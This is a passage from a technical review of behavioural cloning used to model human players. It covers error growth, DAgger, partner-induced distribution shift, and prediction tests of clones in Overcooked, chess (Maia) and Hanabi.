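In a longer version, there are five slot machines, and the hidden fact is which one is best. The expert chooses the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. The best machine pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its own choice as the expert's, the probability that machine 3 is the best one becomes

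$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.25}{0.6 \times 0.25 + 4 \times 0.1 \times 0.75} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The probability started at one fifth, so losing has made machine 3 look better. If the model ignores who would have made the choice and uses only the result, the probability falls to

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 4 \times 0.75} \approx 0.08$$

Ortega and colleagues published three runs of 20 rounds for each model. The model that treated its own choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two of its three runs. The model that used only the results was mostly choosing the best machine by the end of each run.

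Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) studied a similar problem over 2,000 rounds in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. In some settings, the learner that relied only on recordings repeated its first random choice for the whole run, so it succeeded in one run out of five. In others it matched the expert, and a small change in the settings could switch it between these outcomes. It did better when the expert made more mistakes, because an erratic expert's choices are weaker evidence. A learner that took into account that its past choices were its own matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information.

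How far this applies to models of people depends on what is hidden. If the hidden variable is only the person's own habit, a clone's earlier actions should count as evidence of that habit. Once it has gone clockwise, it should be more likely to keep going clockwise. Ignoring its own choice would bring back the 1-in-16 problem. The delusion arises when the hidden variable also affects the rest of the world. *Overcooked* has few such variables, because both players see the whole kitchen.

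A clone may be more likely to misread its partner in Hanabi. In recorded games between regular teammates, a player's hints are evidence of a convention that both players share. If a clone picks a convention at random, gives a hint that follows it and then counts that hint as evidence about its partner, it could wrongly conclude that a partner who has never used the convention shares it.

Ortega and colleagues also explain why a larger set of recordings doesn't generally solve the problem. Suppose the recorded expert opened box 1 and the model chooses box 2. The recording doesn't show what would have happened next. The researcher could switch to a recording in which the expert opened box 2, but the prize was probably somewhere else in that one. They propose letting the model act while an expert who knows the hidden fact says what they would have done at each step. If what the model observes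 reveals the hidden fact anyway, the error becomes small.

### Memory, hidden variables and inner speech

The main remedies each relax some of the assumptions and leave others in place.

| Remedy | What it relaxes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Richer inputs | That the recorded situation was complete | The other four assumptions, and the risk of misleading clues |
| Memory of earlier play | That the policy is fixed, and that people are interchangeable once their habits show | Behaviour towards AI partners, and who was in the recordings |
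| A hidden type for each run | That people are interchangeable | The same two, and any change during the run |
| Generated inner speech | That people are interchangeable and, in part, that the input was complete and the policy fixed | Behaviour towards AI partners, and who was in the recordings |

It is still hard to train clones to use memory well. Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, trained robot clones on tasks that require memory, such as entering a seven-digit password on a keypad that doesn't show how many digits have been pressed. They argue that recordings can contain only a tiny share of the possible histories, because the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. To test this, they trained the clone to keep track of how many buttons it had pressed, which the task requires. The clone got better at this on recorded runs but much worse on its own runs,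 and its success rate fell from about 56 to 19 per cent.

Two changes did help. Clones that learned to predict 50 future actions at a time relied less on misleading patterns than clones that predicted 10. Sobol Mark and colleagues also used a vision-language model (one that handles both images and text) to pick out a few key moments, such as each button press, and gave the clone these instead of the full history. On real robots, this gave a success rate 70 per cent higher than the best alternative. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) also tested training the clone to predict its past actions as well as future ones, and found no clear benefit from that alone. Key moments could be a useful memory for human models too, but a summary of what matters for the task may leave out the habits that distinguish one person from another.

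Hidden variables avoid the need to store a long history. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes, 2026) lists several methods that use them, including one that adds a hidden style variable to adversarial imitation. GAMMA, which later experiments tested with human partners, uses a hidden variable to generate varied training partners. The variable must persist from one action to the next. Diffusion models, which build an action by gradually removing noise, can represent several ways of acting in one situation. But if such a model draws each action independently and sees only the current position, it still keeps to one way round the kitchen in only 1 run out of 16.

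The hidden variable that Trivedi and colleagues add is a short piece of language. They take the idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people guide their actions with silent inner speech. If $m$ is the inner speech, the probability of an action is

$$p(a \mid s) = \int p(a \mid s, m)\, p(m \mid s)\, dm$$

The recordings contain no inner speech, so the researchers generate it. They show a vision-language model eight recordings at a time and ask it to write the thoughts that would distinguish each one. They convert the thoughts for each recording into a list of numbers and train a clone to predict actions from the situation and this list. A separate network learns to produce inner speech from recent images. When the clone runs, this network supplies new inner speech at fixed intervals, and the clone acts on it until the next update. A researcher can also write the first piece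 of inner speech to steer the clone towards a certain style.

In a task where a robot arm lines up a box, this raised the success rate from 66 per cent for a comparable plain clone to 80 per cent, but made the behaviour slightly less varied. Settings chosen for variety gave a success rate of 72 per cent and more varied behaviour than the plain clone's. In *Overcooked*, the average team score rose from 115.8 to 151.8 in Cramped Room and from 215.8 to 227.6 in Asymmetric Advantages.

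The partner in those games was a human proxy, so the scores don't measure how well the method works with people, and a higher score doesn't by itself mean more humanlike behaviour. It is also unclear how much the content of the speech matters, because on the box task, replacing it with a random list of numbers worked less well than language but still beat the plain clone. A model infers the "thoughts" from observed behaviour, so it can't recover a reason that left no visible trace.

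None of these methods can show how people treat an AI partner if the recordings contain only human partners. Carroll and colleagues suggest periodically recording new games between people and the current agent and retraining the clone on them. This addresses the assumption directly, but retraining the agent on the improved clone changes the partner again, so the latest recordings show how people behaved with the previous agent.

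## How errors grow when a clone acts and an agent adapts to it

Even if people behaved exactly as cloning assumes, a clone would make errors because it learns from a limited number of recordings. How much those errors reduce performance depends on what happens after each one. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the loss in performance can grow with the square of the length of the run.

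### The quadratic bound

Suppose a run has $T$ steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1. Assume for now that the person always does the same thing in the same situation. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the clone chooses a different action from the person at step $t$, in the situations that the person reaches when acting alone. The clone's error rate, $\varepsilon$, is the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over the run, and a test on held-out recordings estimates it.

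1. Until its first error, the clone has done exactly what the person would have done, so it is still in a situation that the person could have reached. The chance that the first error comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$.
2. After that error, the clone may be somewhere that no recording covers. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at that step and at every later one, which makes $T - t + 1$ in total.
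3. Multiplying the chance by the cost and adding up the steps gives a limit on the extra cost. If $C$ is the expected total cost, $\hat{\pi}$ the clone and $\pi_H$ the person,

$$C(\hat{\pi}) - C(\pi_H) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T - t + 1) \;\le\; T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2 \varepsilon$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make an error, and the other from the number of steps that an error can spoil.

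Suppose a clone has a 1 per cent chance of an error at each step of a 400-step game, and never recovers. By step $t$ it has gone off course with probability $1 - 0.99^t$. The expected number of steps off course is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{400} \left(1 - 0.99^t\right) = 400 - 99\left(1 - 0.99^{400}\right) \approx 303$$

This clone predicts 99 per cent of recorded actions correctly but spends three quarters of the game off course. A clone that recovers at once makes about $400 \times 0.01 = 4$ errors in the same game. The formula $T^2\varepsilon$ gives 1,600, more than the game's 400 steps, so the quadratic growth is easier to see in short runs. On average, the clone that never recovers spends 0.53 steps off course in a 10-step run and 1.97 in a 20-step run, nearly four times as many.

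Real tasks fall between these extremes. In *Overcooked*, a cook who walks past the onions can turn round, but the clones that got stuck against their partners needed a random action to free them. In Hanabi, a player who loses the team's third life can't recover.

People also vary their actions, so counting mismatches exaggerates a clone's error. A clone that exactly matched the earlier cook's probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would still choose differently from the cook 54 per cent of the time. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the clone's probabilities and the person's, is zero for this clone, and the derivation also works if $\varepsilon_t$ is defined as this distance.

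### DAgger

The clone's errors grow because it has learned only from situations that the person reached. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposes also asking the person what they would do in situations that the clone reaches, a method called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation).

1. Record the person doing the task and train a clone.
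2. Let the clone act, and save the situations it reaches. In early rounds the person can take some of the actions, so that a poor clone doesn't spend the whole run in irrelevant situations.
3. Ask the person what they would do in each saved situation.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new clone and return to step 2.
5. After the last round, keep the clone that does best in validation.

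The guarantee has two parts. Suppose a clone has an error rate of $\varepsilon$ in the situations it reaches by itself, and that one wrong action adds at most $u$ to the remaining cost if the person then takes over. Now imagine that the clone plays the first few steps and the person finishes the run. Moving the handover one step later adds at most $u$ times the chance of an error at that step. Moving it all the way to the end of the run gives

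$$C(\hat{\pi}) \le C(\pi_H) + u\,T\,\varepsilon$$

If the person can correct any mistake immediately, $u$ is about 1 and the extra loss over the 400-step game is about 4. If a mistake is irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is again quadratic in $T$.

Ross and colleagues also proved that DAgger finds such a clone after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $T$, given enough data in each round and a suitable loss function. At least one of the clones then has an error rate in its own situations close to the lowest that any single policy of the chosen type could achieve across the situations from all the rounds. If the network can't represent what the person does, that lowest rate stays high however many rounds the researcher runs.

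*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) points out that DAgger also makes it hard for experts to give useful corrections, because it constantly switches between their actions and the machine's. One variant, HG-DAgger, lets the expert decide when to take over. But *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found that this did not stop robots from idling or repeating the same alignment when the expert's choices had depended on more than the current situation. When the goal is to model human behaviour, people may also answer with what they ought to do and leave out the slips they would really make.

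### When longer runs do less harm

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra showed that plain cloning can often avoid quadratic growth without asking the person anything further. They analyse whole runs instead of single steps. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the clone and a deterministic person disagree at least once in a run. This probability is the same whether the clone or the person is acting, because their runs are identical up to the first disagreement. The expected reward lost is then at most $R\rho$, where $R$ is the largest total reward possible in a run.

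This doesn't help a clone whose error rate stays at 1 per cent per step, since its $\rho$ over 400 steps is 98 per cent. The new result concerns how quickly $\rho$ shrinks as recordings accumulate. Adding up the cross-entropy loss over a run gives the negative logarithm of the probability that the clone assigns to the person's whole sequence of actions, so minimising it fits complete runs. Suppose the researcher chooses from a finite set of policies $\Pi$ that includes the person's. With $n$ recorded runs and with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

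$$J(\pi_H) - J(\hat{\pi}) \;\le\; \frac{8R \,\ln\!\left(2|\Pi|/\delta\right)}{n}$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the set. The length of the run doesn't appear. If the only reward is a fixed prize for finishing, a longer task is no harder to clone. If every step earns something, $R$ grows with the length and so does the shortfall, but only linearly. This works because a longer run contains more examples of the same policy, provided that one network acts at every step. If each step has its own network, the quadratic growth can return.

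The result is weaker when the person's choices are partly random. In the worst case, with a reward at every step, doubling the task's length quadruples the number of recordings needed to keep the total shortfall in reward fixed. If the person is deterministic, the number only doubles. Asking the person further questions doesn't improve this worst case in general. The number of recordings needed grows linearly again if no single action changes the expected total reward by more than a fixed amount, which is more plausible in a kitchen than in Hanabi.

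Foster and colleagues also tested the prediction on trained neural networks. Longer runs did not significantly increase the shortfall for a simulated walking robot or an Atari game. They did increase it in a task that involved closing brackets in the right order, because longer sequences required a more complicated expert. Each clone had the same architecture as its expert, so the candidate policies were certain to include the expert's, which is not guaranteed when a clone is trained on recordings of people.

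| Condition for the best result | Recordings of people |
|---|---|
| Training minimises the cross-entropy loss | Usually met |
| One network acts at every time step | Usually met |
| The person always acts the same way in a given situation | Not met |
| The candidate policies include the person's | Unlikely, because the inputs leave out memories, habits and intentions |
| The runs are independent examples of one policy | Doubtful, because players differ and learn between games |
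| The clone acts in the environment where the recordings came from | Not met when the partner changes |

Missing inputs can undo much of the improvement. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied the case where no candidate policy matches the expert, for instance because the expert uses the whole history and the clone sees only the present. Even if one candidate produces runs very similar to the expert's, cloning can select another whose error grows with the length of the run. They proved that any training method that adds up a separate loss for each step can have this problem, even if it consults the expert during training. In the experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), cloning errors grew strongly with the length of the run when the clone could not represent the expert, and DAgger's errors grew less.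 The paper suggests that this mismatch may matter more than a shortage of recordings.

In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) ruled out a shortage of data as the cause of their clones' failures. They wrote programs that move a simulated robot arm as a human might, with smooth, varied movements that depend on more than the current situation, and trained clones on a continuous stream of new demonstrations from these programs. On two tasks, clones that chose one action at a time still failed almost completely, while clones that committed to 25 actions at a time did far better.

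One explanation is that choosing more often gives errors more chances to build up. Park and Levine doubt that this fully explains the result, because other researchers found that a clone choosing at every step could do just as well if it acted on an older observation. In another experiment, with fixed datasets, Park and Levine's clones kept improving at the task long after loss on held-out data had begun to rise. The experiment measured success at a task, not resemblance to a person, but it gives another reason not to choose a clone by its prediction loss alone.

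How fast errors grow also depends on the type of action. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that look easy to control. With a fixed list of actions, as in *Overcooked* and Hanabi, errors grow at most polynomially.

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the recordings contain random slips and examines how many recordings a learner needs to match the expert without the slips. If the learner has only the recordings, the number can grow exponentially with the length of the run. For example, if an expert slips at 5 per cent of steps, only about one 100-step run in 170 contains no slips. Asking the expert about situations that the learner reaches makes the growth polynomial.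 The result matters to researchers who want a clone to play better than the people it copies, but a model of a person should keep the slips.

### How a new partner changes the clone's errors

A cloned cook shares the kitchen with a partner whose moves help determine what the cook faces next. The partner's policy, $\pi$, is therefore part of the clone's environment, just as a frozen clone is part of the agent's. The partner is a person in the recordings but an agent during training, and each update to the agent changes the clone's environment, even though the rules of the game stay the same. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, explain that the guarantees for cloning become empty when the environment changes in this way. If the change leads to situations that never occur in the recordings, even infinitely many recordings can't determine what the expert would do there. They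 have changes such as icy roads in mind, but a new partner can have the same effect.

The agent's score with the clone is therefore a reliable guide to its score with a person only if the clone is accurate in the right situations. To find out which these are, imagine that the agent plays with the person while a researcher also draws an action from the clone at every step. If the researcher matches the draws as closely as possible, the chance of a disagreement in situation $s$ is the total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}$. While the clone and the person agree, the game is the same with either of them. If one disagreement can change the expected remaining score by at most $u$, then

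$$\left| J(\pi, \hat{\pi}_H) - J(\pi, \pi_H) \right| \;\le\; u \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim (\pi,\, \pi_H)} \Big[ \mathrm{TV}\big(\pi_H(\cdot \mid s_t),\, \hat{\pi}_H(\cdot \mid s_t)\big) \Big]$$

Here $J(\pi, \hat{\pi}_H)$ is the agent's expected score with the clone and $J(\pi, \pi_H)$ is its expected score with the person. The expectation is over the situations that this agent and this person reach together. A similar argument works for the situations that the agent and the clone reach together. A held-out test covers neither set, because the recordings contain only situations that two people reached together. A researcher can generate any number of situations by running the agent with the clone, but doesn't know what a person would do in them.

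Even in the right situations, the clone must be very accurate. If each disagreement between the clone and the person changes the score by at most one soup, or 20 points, an average distance of 1 per cent over 400 steps allows a gap of up to 80 points between the agent's scores with the two partners. To justify training with the clone, the bound must be small for both the agent that scores best with the clone and the one that would score best with the person. If each agent's score with the clone is within $\Delta$ of its score with the person, the trained agent can score up to $2\Delta$ less with the person than the best possible agent would.

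Suppose people rarely pass onions across the counter, so this situation makes up only 1 in 1,000 recorded steps. A clone that is always wrong in that situation and always right elsewhere has an average error of 0.1 per cent on the recordings. If an agent then learns to pass onions and the situation comes up in 1 in 5 steps, the clone's average error rises to 20 per cent, although the clone hasn't changed.

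In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) use the largest ratio of this kind in their bound for cloning in two-player games. The numerator is how often a situation arises when the best response to a clone plays against a real expert, and the denominator is how often it arises when the two experts play each other. If the best response leads to a situation that never arises between the experts, the ratio is infinite. Freihaut and colleagues built a game where this happens and no method that relies only on recordings can find a good solution, even with unlimited data. Their theorem concerns competitive games between experts who already play optimally against each other, so it doesn't directly apply to teams of ordinary people. But training a cooperative agent with a clone can lead it to the same kind of unfamiliar situation, even though it isn't trained to exploit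 its human partner.

People may also behave differently in familiar situations when their partner is an AI. Carroll and colleagues report that their clones predicted people's behaviour much less well when those people had AI partners. Unfamiliar situations, changed behaviour or both could explain this.

### Why optimisation makes the errors worse

Training moves the agent towards behaviour that scores well with the clone, and some of that behaviour scores well only because the clone imitates people inaccurately. For example, recorded players might usually step aside for a partner carrying soup, and a clone might learn to step aside for anyone. The agent can then learn to walk straight at its partner, and it will collide with a person who doesn't move.

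Overrated strategies win even if the clone is as likely to underrate a strategy as to overrate it. Suppose an agent can choose between ten strategies, each truly worth 10 points with a person. The clone misjudges each one by an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.54 on average, so the strategy that looks best seems to be worth

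$$10 + 2 \times 1.54 \approx 13.1$$

The strategy is worth 10 when used with a person. Searching over more strategies makes the estimate less accurate, and the best-looking of 1,000 such strategies would seem to be worth about 16.5.

So far the agent has lost nothing, because all the strategies are equally good. But suppose one of the ten is truly worth 12, and the clone judges it correctly because the recordings contain many examples of it. The other nine are unfamiliar, worth 10, and misjudged as before. The chance that at least one of them looks better than 12 is

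$$1 - 0.841^9 \approx 0.79$$

About four times out of five, the agent replaces a good strategy that people know with a worse one that the clone misjudges.

A second clone can reveal the inflated estimate only if its errors differ from the first clone's. Its estimate for the winner among the ten equal strategies will average 10 if the two clones' errors are independent, but about 12.5 if their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Human proxies trained on the other half of the same recordings may well have correlated errors.

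Real training adjusts a policy gradually instead of choosing from a list. Similar policies share many of the clone's errors, so a million slightly different policies give fewer than a million independent chances to find a large error. Trying more policies still makes finding one more likely, which is one reason some researchers penalise a policy for moving far from a clone.

### Collecting new games with the agent

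Carroll and colleagues suggest the most direct remedy, which is to record people playing new games with the current agent and retrain. Like DAgger, this collects data in the situations that now arise. But people play the game themselves instead of saying what they would do in a clone's place, so the recordings include their slips and reactions to an AI partner. An agent that has learned to walk at the clone will also walk at people, and the next clone can learn that people don't always step aside.

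But each round needs human players. The original *Overcooked* recordings came to about 80 games across the five kitchens. Ten more rounds of that size would require about 800 more games, and the researcher would have to train a new agent after each round. A later change to the agent could require another round, so the researcher loses much of the convenience that made a clone attractive.

Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on how researchers measure the expert's effort. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) accepts that plain cloning is hard to beat when they count complete runs. It proves that a version of DAgger can require less effort when they count each situation the expert labels, provided that mistakes are easy to recover from. Counting situations suits an expert who answers questions about them one at a time, but a volunteer who plays with an agent supplies whole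 games.

Repeating the process may not converge either. DAgger's guarantee assumes that the person follows the same policy in every round. If people adapt to each new agent, the older recordings become out of date, but discarding them would leave very little data.

Goel and colleagues' method suggests an easier precaution: stopping a simulated game when the recordings no longer determine what the clone should do. They compare a policy with a small set of others that also fit the recordings, and stop at the first disagreement. When the clone plays with a new partner, this could show how much of the simulated game to trust, though not what a person would do next. Their guarantee still requires observations of the expert in the new environment, but not records of the expert's actions there.

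New games also correct some errors more easily than others. If the clone overrates a strategy, the agent adopts it and people's play soon reveals the mistake, but if the clone underrates a strategy, the agent avoids it and the new games contain no evidence about it. One of Freihaut and colleagues' algorithms addresses this by steering play towards the situations where the clone and the expert differ most, and asking the expert what to do there. It works even in games where recordings alone are useless, but in their bound, halving the remaining gap takes about 256 times as many questions.

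## Tests of clones on recorded human behaviour

Before a clone plays with anyone, researchers usually test how well it predicts recorded human actions kept out of its training data. The test needs no new volunteers. Anyone with the same recordings can repeat it and compare two clones on the same decisions. It also exposes basic failures, since a clone that can't predict people in ordinary situations is unlikely to do better in strange ones.

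### Three scores for the same prediction

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) uses move-matching accuracy, how often the model predicts the move a person made. *UniMaia* (2026), another chess study, also uses expected accuracy, the probability that the model gave to the person's move. The third common score is the cross-entropy loss that cloning minimises.

These scores can disagree. Take the earlier cook, who interacts 60 per cent of the time, stands still 30 per cent and steps left 10 per cent. One clone gives these actions their true probabilities. Another is certain that the cook will interact. Both have a move-matching accuracy of 60 per cent. The expected accuracy of the first clone is

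$$0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.46$$

and that of the second is 0.60, so this score favours the clone that is wrong about the cook. The cross-entropy loss favours the right one. It is about 0.90 for the first clone and infinite for the second, which gave a probability of zero to things the cook did.

Move-matching accuracy also does not reflect how a clone will choose its actions. The first clone behaves like the cook if it samples its actions from its predicted probabilities. If it always takes the most probable action, it never stands still or steps left, but its accuracy score is the same. When each of a person's blunders is an unlikely action, a clone that always takes the most probable action will rarely blunder and may play better than the people it copies.

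### Chess, the most favourable case

Chess is unusually well suited to prediction tests because both players see the whole board, websites record every move, and each player has a rating that measures their skill. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) used games from Lichess, a free website where people had played more than a billion games.

"Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior: Chess as a Model System" first tested whether ordinary chess engines could predict people's moves. It used 15 versions of the engine Stockfish, each with a different limit on how far ahead it could search, a common way to weaken an engine for human opponents. These versions matched 33 to 41 per cent of people's moves. The strongest versions were generally the best predictors, even of weak players, so weakening the engine did not generally make it play more like a weak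 player. Leela, an engine that learns by self-play, matched at most 46 per cent, and each version did about equally well on players of every level.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's clone, Maia, has a neural network like that of the chess engine Leela but learns from human games. The researchers sorted games into nine bands by the players' ratings, from 1100 to 1900, and trained a separate network on 12 million games from each. For the test, they drew 10,000 games per band. They dropped the first five moves by each player, which people often know by heart, and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, which left about 500,000 positions per band.

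Maia predicted players' moves with 46 to 52.9 per cent accuracy, and each of its networks did best on players rated close to those it had learned from. Letting Maia search ahead before predicting a move made it 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate. Maia predicted blunders better than Leela, although all the models predicted good moves more accurately than bad ones.

The networks for the 1100 and 1900 bands chose the same move in 65 per cent of positions. Much of a clone's accuracy therefore probably comes from moves that both weak and strong players would make, and only the remaining positions can show whether the clone has learned to play at a particular level of skill.

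### Later chess models

*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate networks with a single one that receives the players' ratings as an input. *Playing Dumb* (2026) analyses that network and explains that it sorts ratings into 11 categories, so a researcher can change the simulated player's skill while keeping the position fixed. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) introduced Maia-3 and compared it with earlier models on 884,049 positions.

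| Model | Moves predicted | Sees earlier moves or positions |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 57.1% | Yes |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% | Yes |
| Allie, without search | 55.7% | Yes |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% | Yes |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | No |
| Original Maia, using the nearest rating band | 51.6% | No |

A score of 57 per cent is hard to judge because people with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position. Even a perfect clone would therefore score below 100 per cent, and we can't work out how far below from the 57 per cent alone.

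The last column is relevant to the assumption that the recorded situation contains everything the person acted on. To find the best move in chess, a player needs only the current board and a few facts about castling, captures and repetition. But Monroe and colleagues found that Maia-3 predicted people's moves substantially better when it was also given the previous seven positions, though going back 31 brought no significant further gain. *Otter* (2026) reports a larger effect, with its model predicting 47.61 per cent of moves from the position alone and 55.23 per cent with the clock and the history of the game. People apparently follow plans that the current board doesn't reveal. Prediction tests are good at revealing this kind of missing input, but a clone that predicts better with a history may still misuse it when the history consists of its own moves.

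Models of individual players have a different limit. Monroe and colleagues cite earlier research that identified players from just a few of their games, so moves carry traces of personal style. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) therefore adapts Maia-2 to individual players using little data. But when *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) trained Maia-2 further on the games of particular strong players, its average accuracy on their other games rose by only 0.5 per cent. The paper takes this as a sign that move accuracy measures style poorly. A clone can match most of a person's moves, because most players would have made them, and still miss the few that distinguish that person.

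### Playing short of time

Researchers who test clones on chess usually leave out hurried moves, as McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg did, because these moves are noisy. Dziwniel and Lu (2026) included them in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*. They trained two networks on the same 1.8 billion positions, but gave only one of them the time limits, both players' remaining time and how quickly the players had been moving.

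On about 1.5 million new positions, the network with the clock predicted 56.19 per cent of moves and the one without it 55.46 per cent. A researcher who saw only this gap of 0.73 points might reasonably leave the clock out. But when players had less than 5 per cent of their starting time left, the gap was 2.45 points. These positions made up only 3.2 per cent of the test, so they contributed

$$0.032 \times 2.45 \approx 0.08$$

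percentage points to the overall difference.

The difference in behaviour was much clearer. Dziwniel and Lu drew moves from each network's probabilities and used Stockfish to measure how much worse they were than the best move, in hundredths of a pawn. People lost 60 per move when they had plenty of time and 136 when they had almost none. When time was nearly out, the network with the clock came within 1.4 of the human figure. The network without the clock had learned an average of relaxed and hurried play, so it lost 14.9 less than people did when time was nearly out and slightly more than they did when there was plenty.

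In positions where people were nearly out of time, they blundered on 11.6 per cent of moves. The network with the clock blundered on 11.4 per cent, and the one without it on 9.5 per cent. To check that the clock was the cause, Dziwniel and Lu kept the boards the same but gave the first network false timing information suggesting that the players had plenty of time. Its blunder rate fell to 9.0 per cent.

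Dziwniel and Lu also compared a larger version of their model with Maia-3. Their model led by only 0.42 points on the kind of positions that Maia-3's developers normally use, but by 1.34 points on the full test and by 4.92 points when players were nearly out of time. The two models differ in other ways too, but scrambling the timing information removed most of the 4.92-point lead. The standard test had therefore filtered out the positions where Maia-3 was weakest. They haven't tested whether people find their model a more humanlike opponent.

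### The convention gap

A clone that misreads its partner's hints in Hanabi can end the game, which is a more serious failure than misjudging the clock in chess, where the clone still plays a reasonable game. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) examined which human conventions clones retain.

Their measure is the convention gap. Each time a player plays a card, a program calculates the probability that it won't fit on a stack, using only what the rules guarantee: the literal content of the hints and the cards the player can see. If $p_i$ is this probability for play $i$, and $f_i$ is 1 if the play fails and 0 if it succeeds, then the gap over $n$ plays is

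$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i$$

Suppose a partner points out a red card at the start of the game. The deck has ten red cards, three of them 1s, and only a 1 can start the stack. If the player sees no other red cards and the hint means only that the card is red, playing it has a 70 per cent chance of failure. If players who immediately play such cards fail only 10 per cent of the time, the gap is 60 percentage points, and they evidently take the hint to mean "play this".

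A positive gap doesn't prove that both players understand the convention. If a partner points out only playable cards, someone who plays them without understanding why will also do better than the literal odds. The gap also doesn't measure skill, since one artificial agent in the study outscored the average human game but had a smaller gap.

That agent came from off-belief learning, the method that did well in the Hanabi challenge without human data. The method trains agents in levels. The first level learns to take hints literally, and each later level learns to expect a partner from the level before, so it can read more into a hint. The gap rises from 1.57 points at level 1 to 21.68 at level 5. It was 26.16 points for people on the website hanab.live over 9,017 plays, and 27.62 in the 1,858 games that Dizdarević and colleagues released. Many of these players belong to a community that teaches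 its conventions, so the figures may not apply to casual players.

Most of the difference between people and the level-5 agent came from rare situations. The clearest example is the finesse, a convention in which a hint about one card signals that the partner should play a different one. After a colour hint about another card, the gap was 61.3 points for people and 13.7 for the agent.

### Which conventions a clone keeps

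Fukushima and Puphal trained one clone on 1,700 of the games that Dizdarević and colleagues released, keeping 158 for testing. They trained a control clone on games by the level-5 agent, using the same network, settings and amount of data. They reasoned that if the control kept its source's conventions but the human clone lost some, a general weakness of cloning couldn't explain the loss. They recorded their predictions before training.

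When paired with a copy of itself, the human clone scored zero in every game, and the control clone scored zero in 97.2 per cent of games. The researchers therefore paired each clone with the level-5 agent for 500 games and measured only the clone's plays. The table gives the convention gap in percentage points, using the hanab.live games as the human reference.

| Card played | People | Level-5 agent | Clone of people |
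|---|---|---|---|
| The newest card, right after a colour hint about it | +51 to +52 | +56.8 | +59.9 |
| Any card, right after a colour hint about another card | +61.3 | +13.7 | −5.7 |
| Any card, right after a number hint about another card | +41.1 | +10.3 | −8.1 |
| The newest card, with no hint about it | +48.8 | +23.5 | −32.0 |
| An older card, with no hint about it | +43.2 | +18.3 | −17.6 |

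The human clone reproduced the common convention that a colour hint means "play this card" but showed no sign of the rarer ones. When it played its newest card without having received a hint about it, the play failed 95.5 per cent of the time, though it made few such plays. The control clone reproduced most of its source's pattern, with a correlation of 0.929 across situations.

Rarity is a plausible explanation. Plays that follow a colour hint about another card make up 1.08 per cent of plays in the released games. People averaged about 23 points per game, and each point is a successful play, so 1,700 games contain about 40,000 plays, of which about 430 are of this kind. A clone could get all of them wrong with almost no effect on its average accuracy.

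The choice of partner makes the evidence weaker than the table suggests. A finesse works only if the player giving the hint intends it, and the level-5 agent hardly ever uses one. A human who read its hints as finesses would probably lose lives too. The control clone can't rule this out, because the agent it copied made little use of the convention. For newest cards without a hint, the control scored +2.6 with the same partner, so the partner alone doesn't explain the human clone's −32.0. But most of the unhinted cards that people played also followed a hint about another card, so these plays too depended on a partner who shares the convention. The hanab.live games are also a demanding reference, because people's gap after a colour hint about another card was 61.3 points there, compared with 48.9 in the games that the clone learned from.

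More data made cloning more faithful, at least for the artificial agent. The correlation between the clone's pattern and the agent's was 0.842 with 1,858 games, 0.916 with 5,000 and 0.967 with 20,000. The clone trained on 20,000 games had an overall gap of 21.22 points, almost the same as the agent's. Fukushima and Puphal had no similar series of dataset sizes for people. They didn't test the larger, refined human proxies of the Hanabi challenge, and they note that the rare conventions may survive at that scale.

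### Worse prediction, better performance

Prediction loss can also rank agents in the wrong order. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), by DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group, reports this from experiments in a simulated playroom full of toys and furniture. One person gave an instruction, such as "please lift the object next to the magenta table", or asked a question, and another person carried out the instruction or answered. The group recorded 610,608 of these exchanges and kept a tenth of them out of training.

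It then trained several agents to take the second person's part and asked people to judge whether the agents had succeeded. A plain clone succeeded 20 per cent of the time. Extra training in connecting words with visual input raised this to 37 per cent, and adding adversarial imitation raised it to 47 per cent. The best agent also practised on replayed human instructions and reached 57 per cent. Judges rated people as successful more than 90 per cent of the time.

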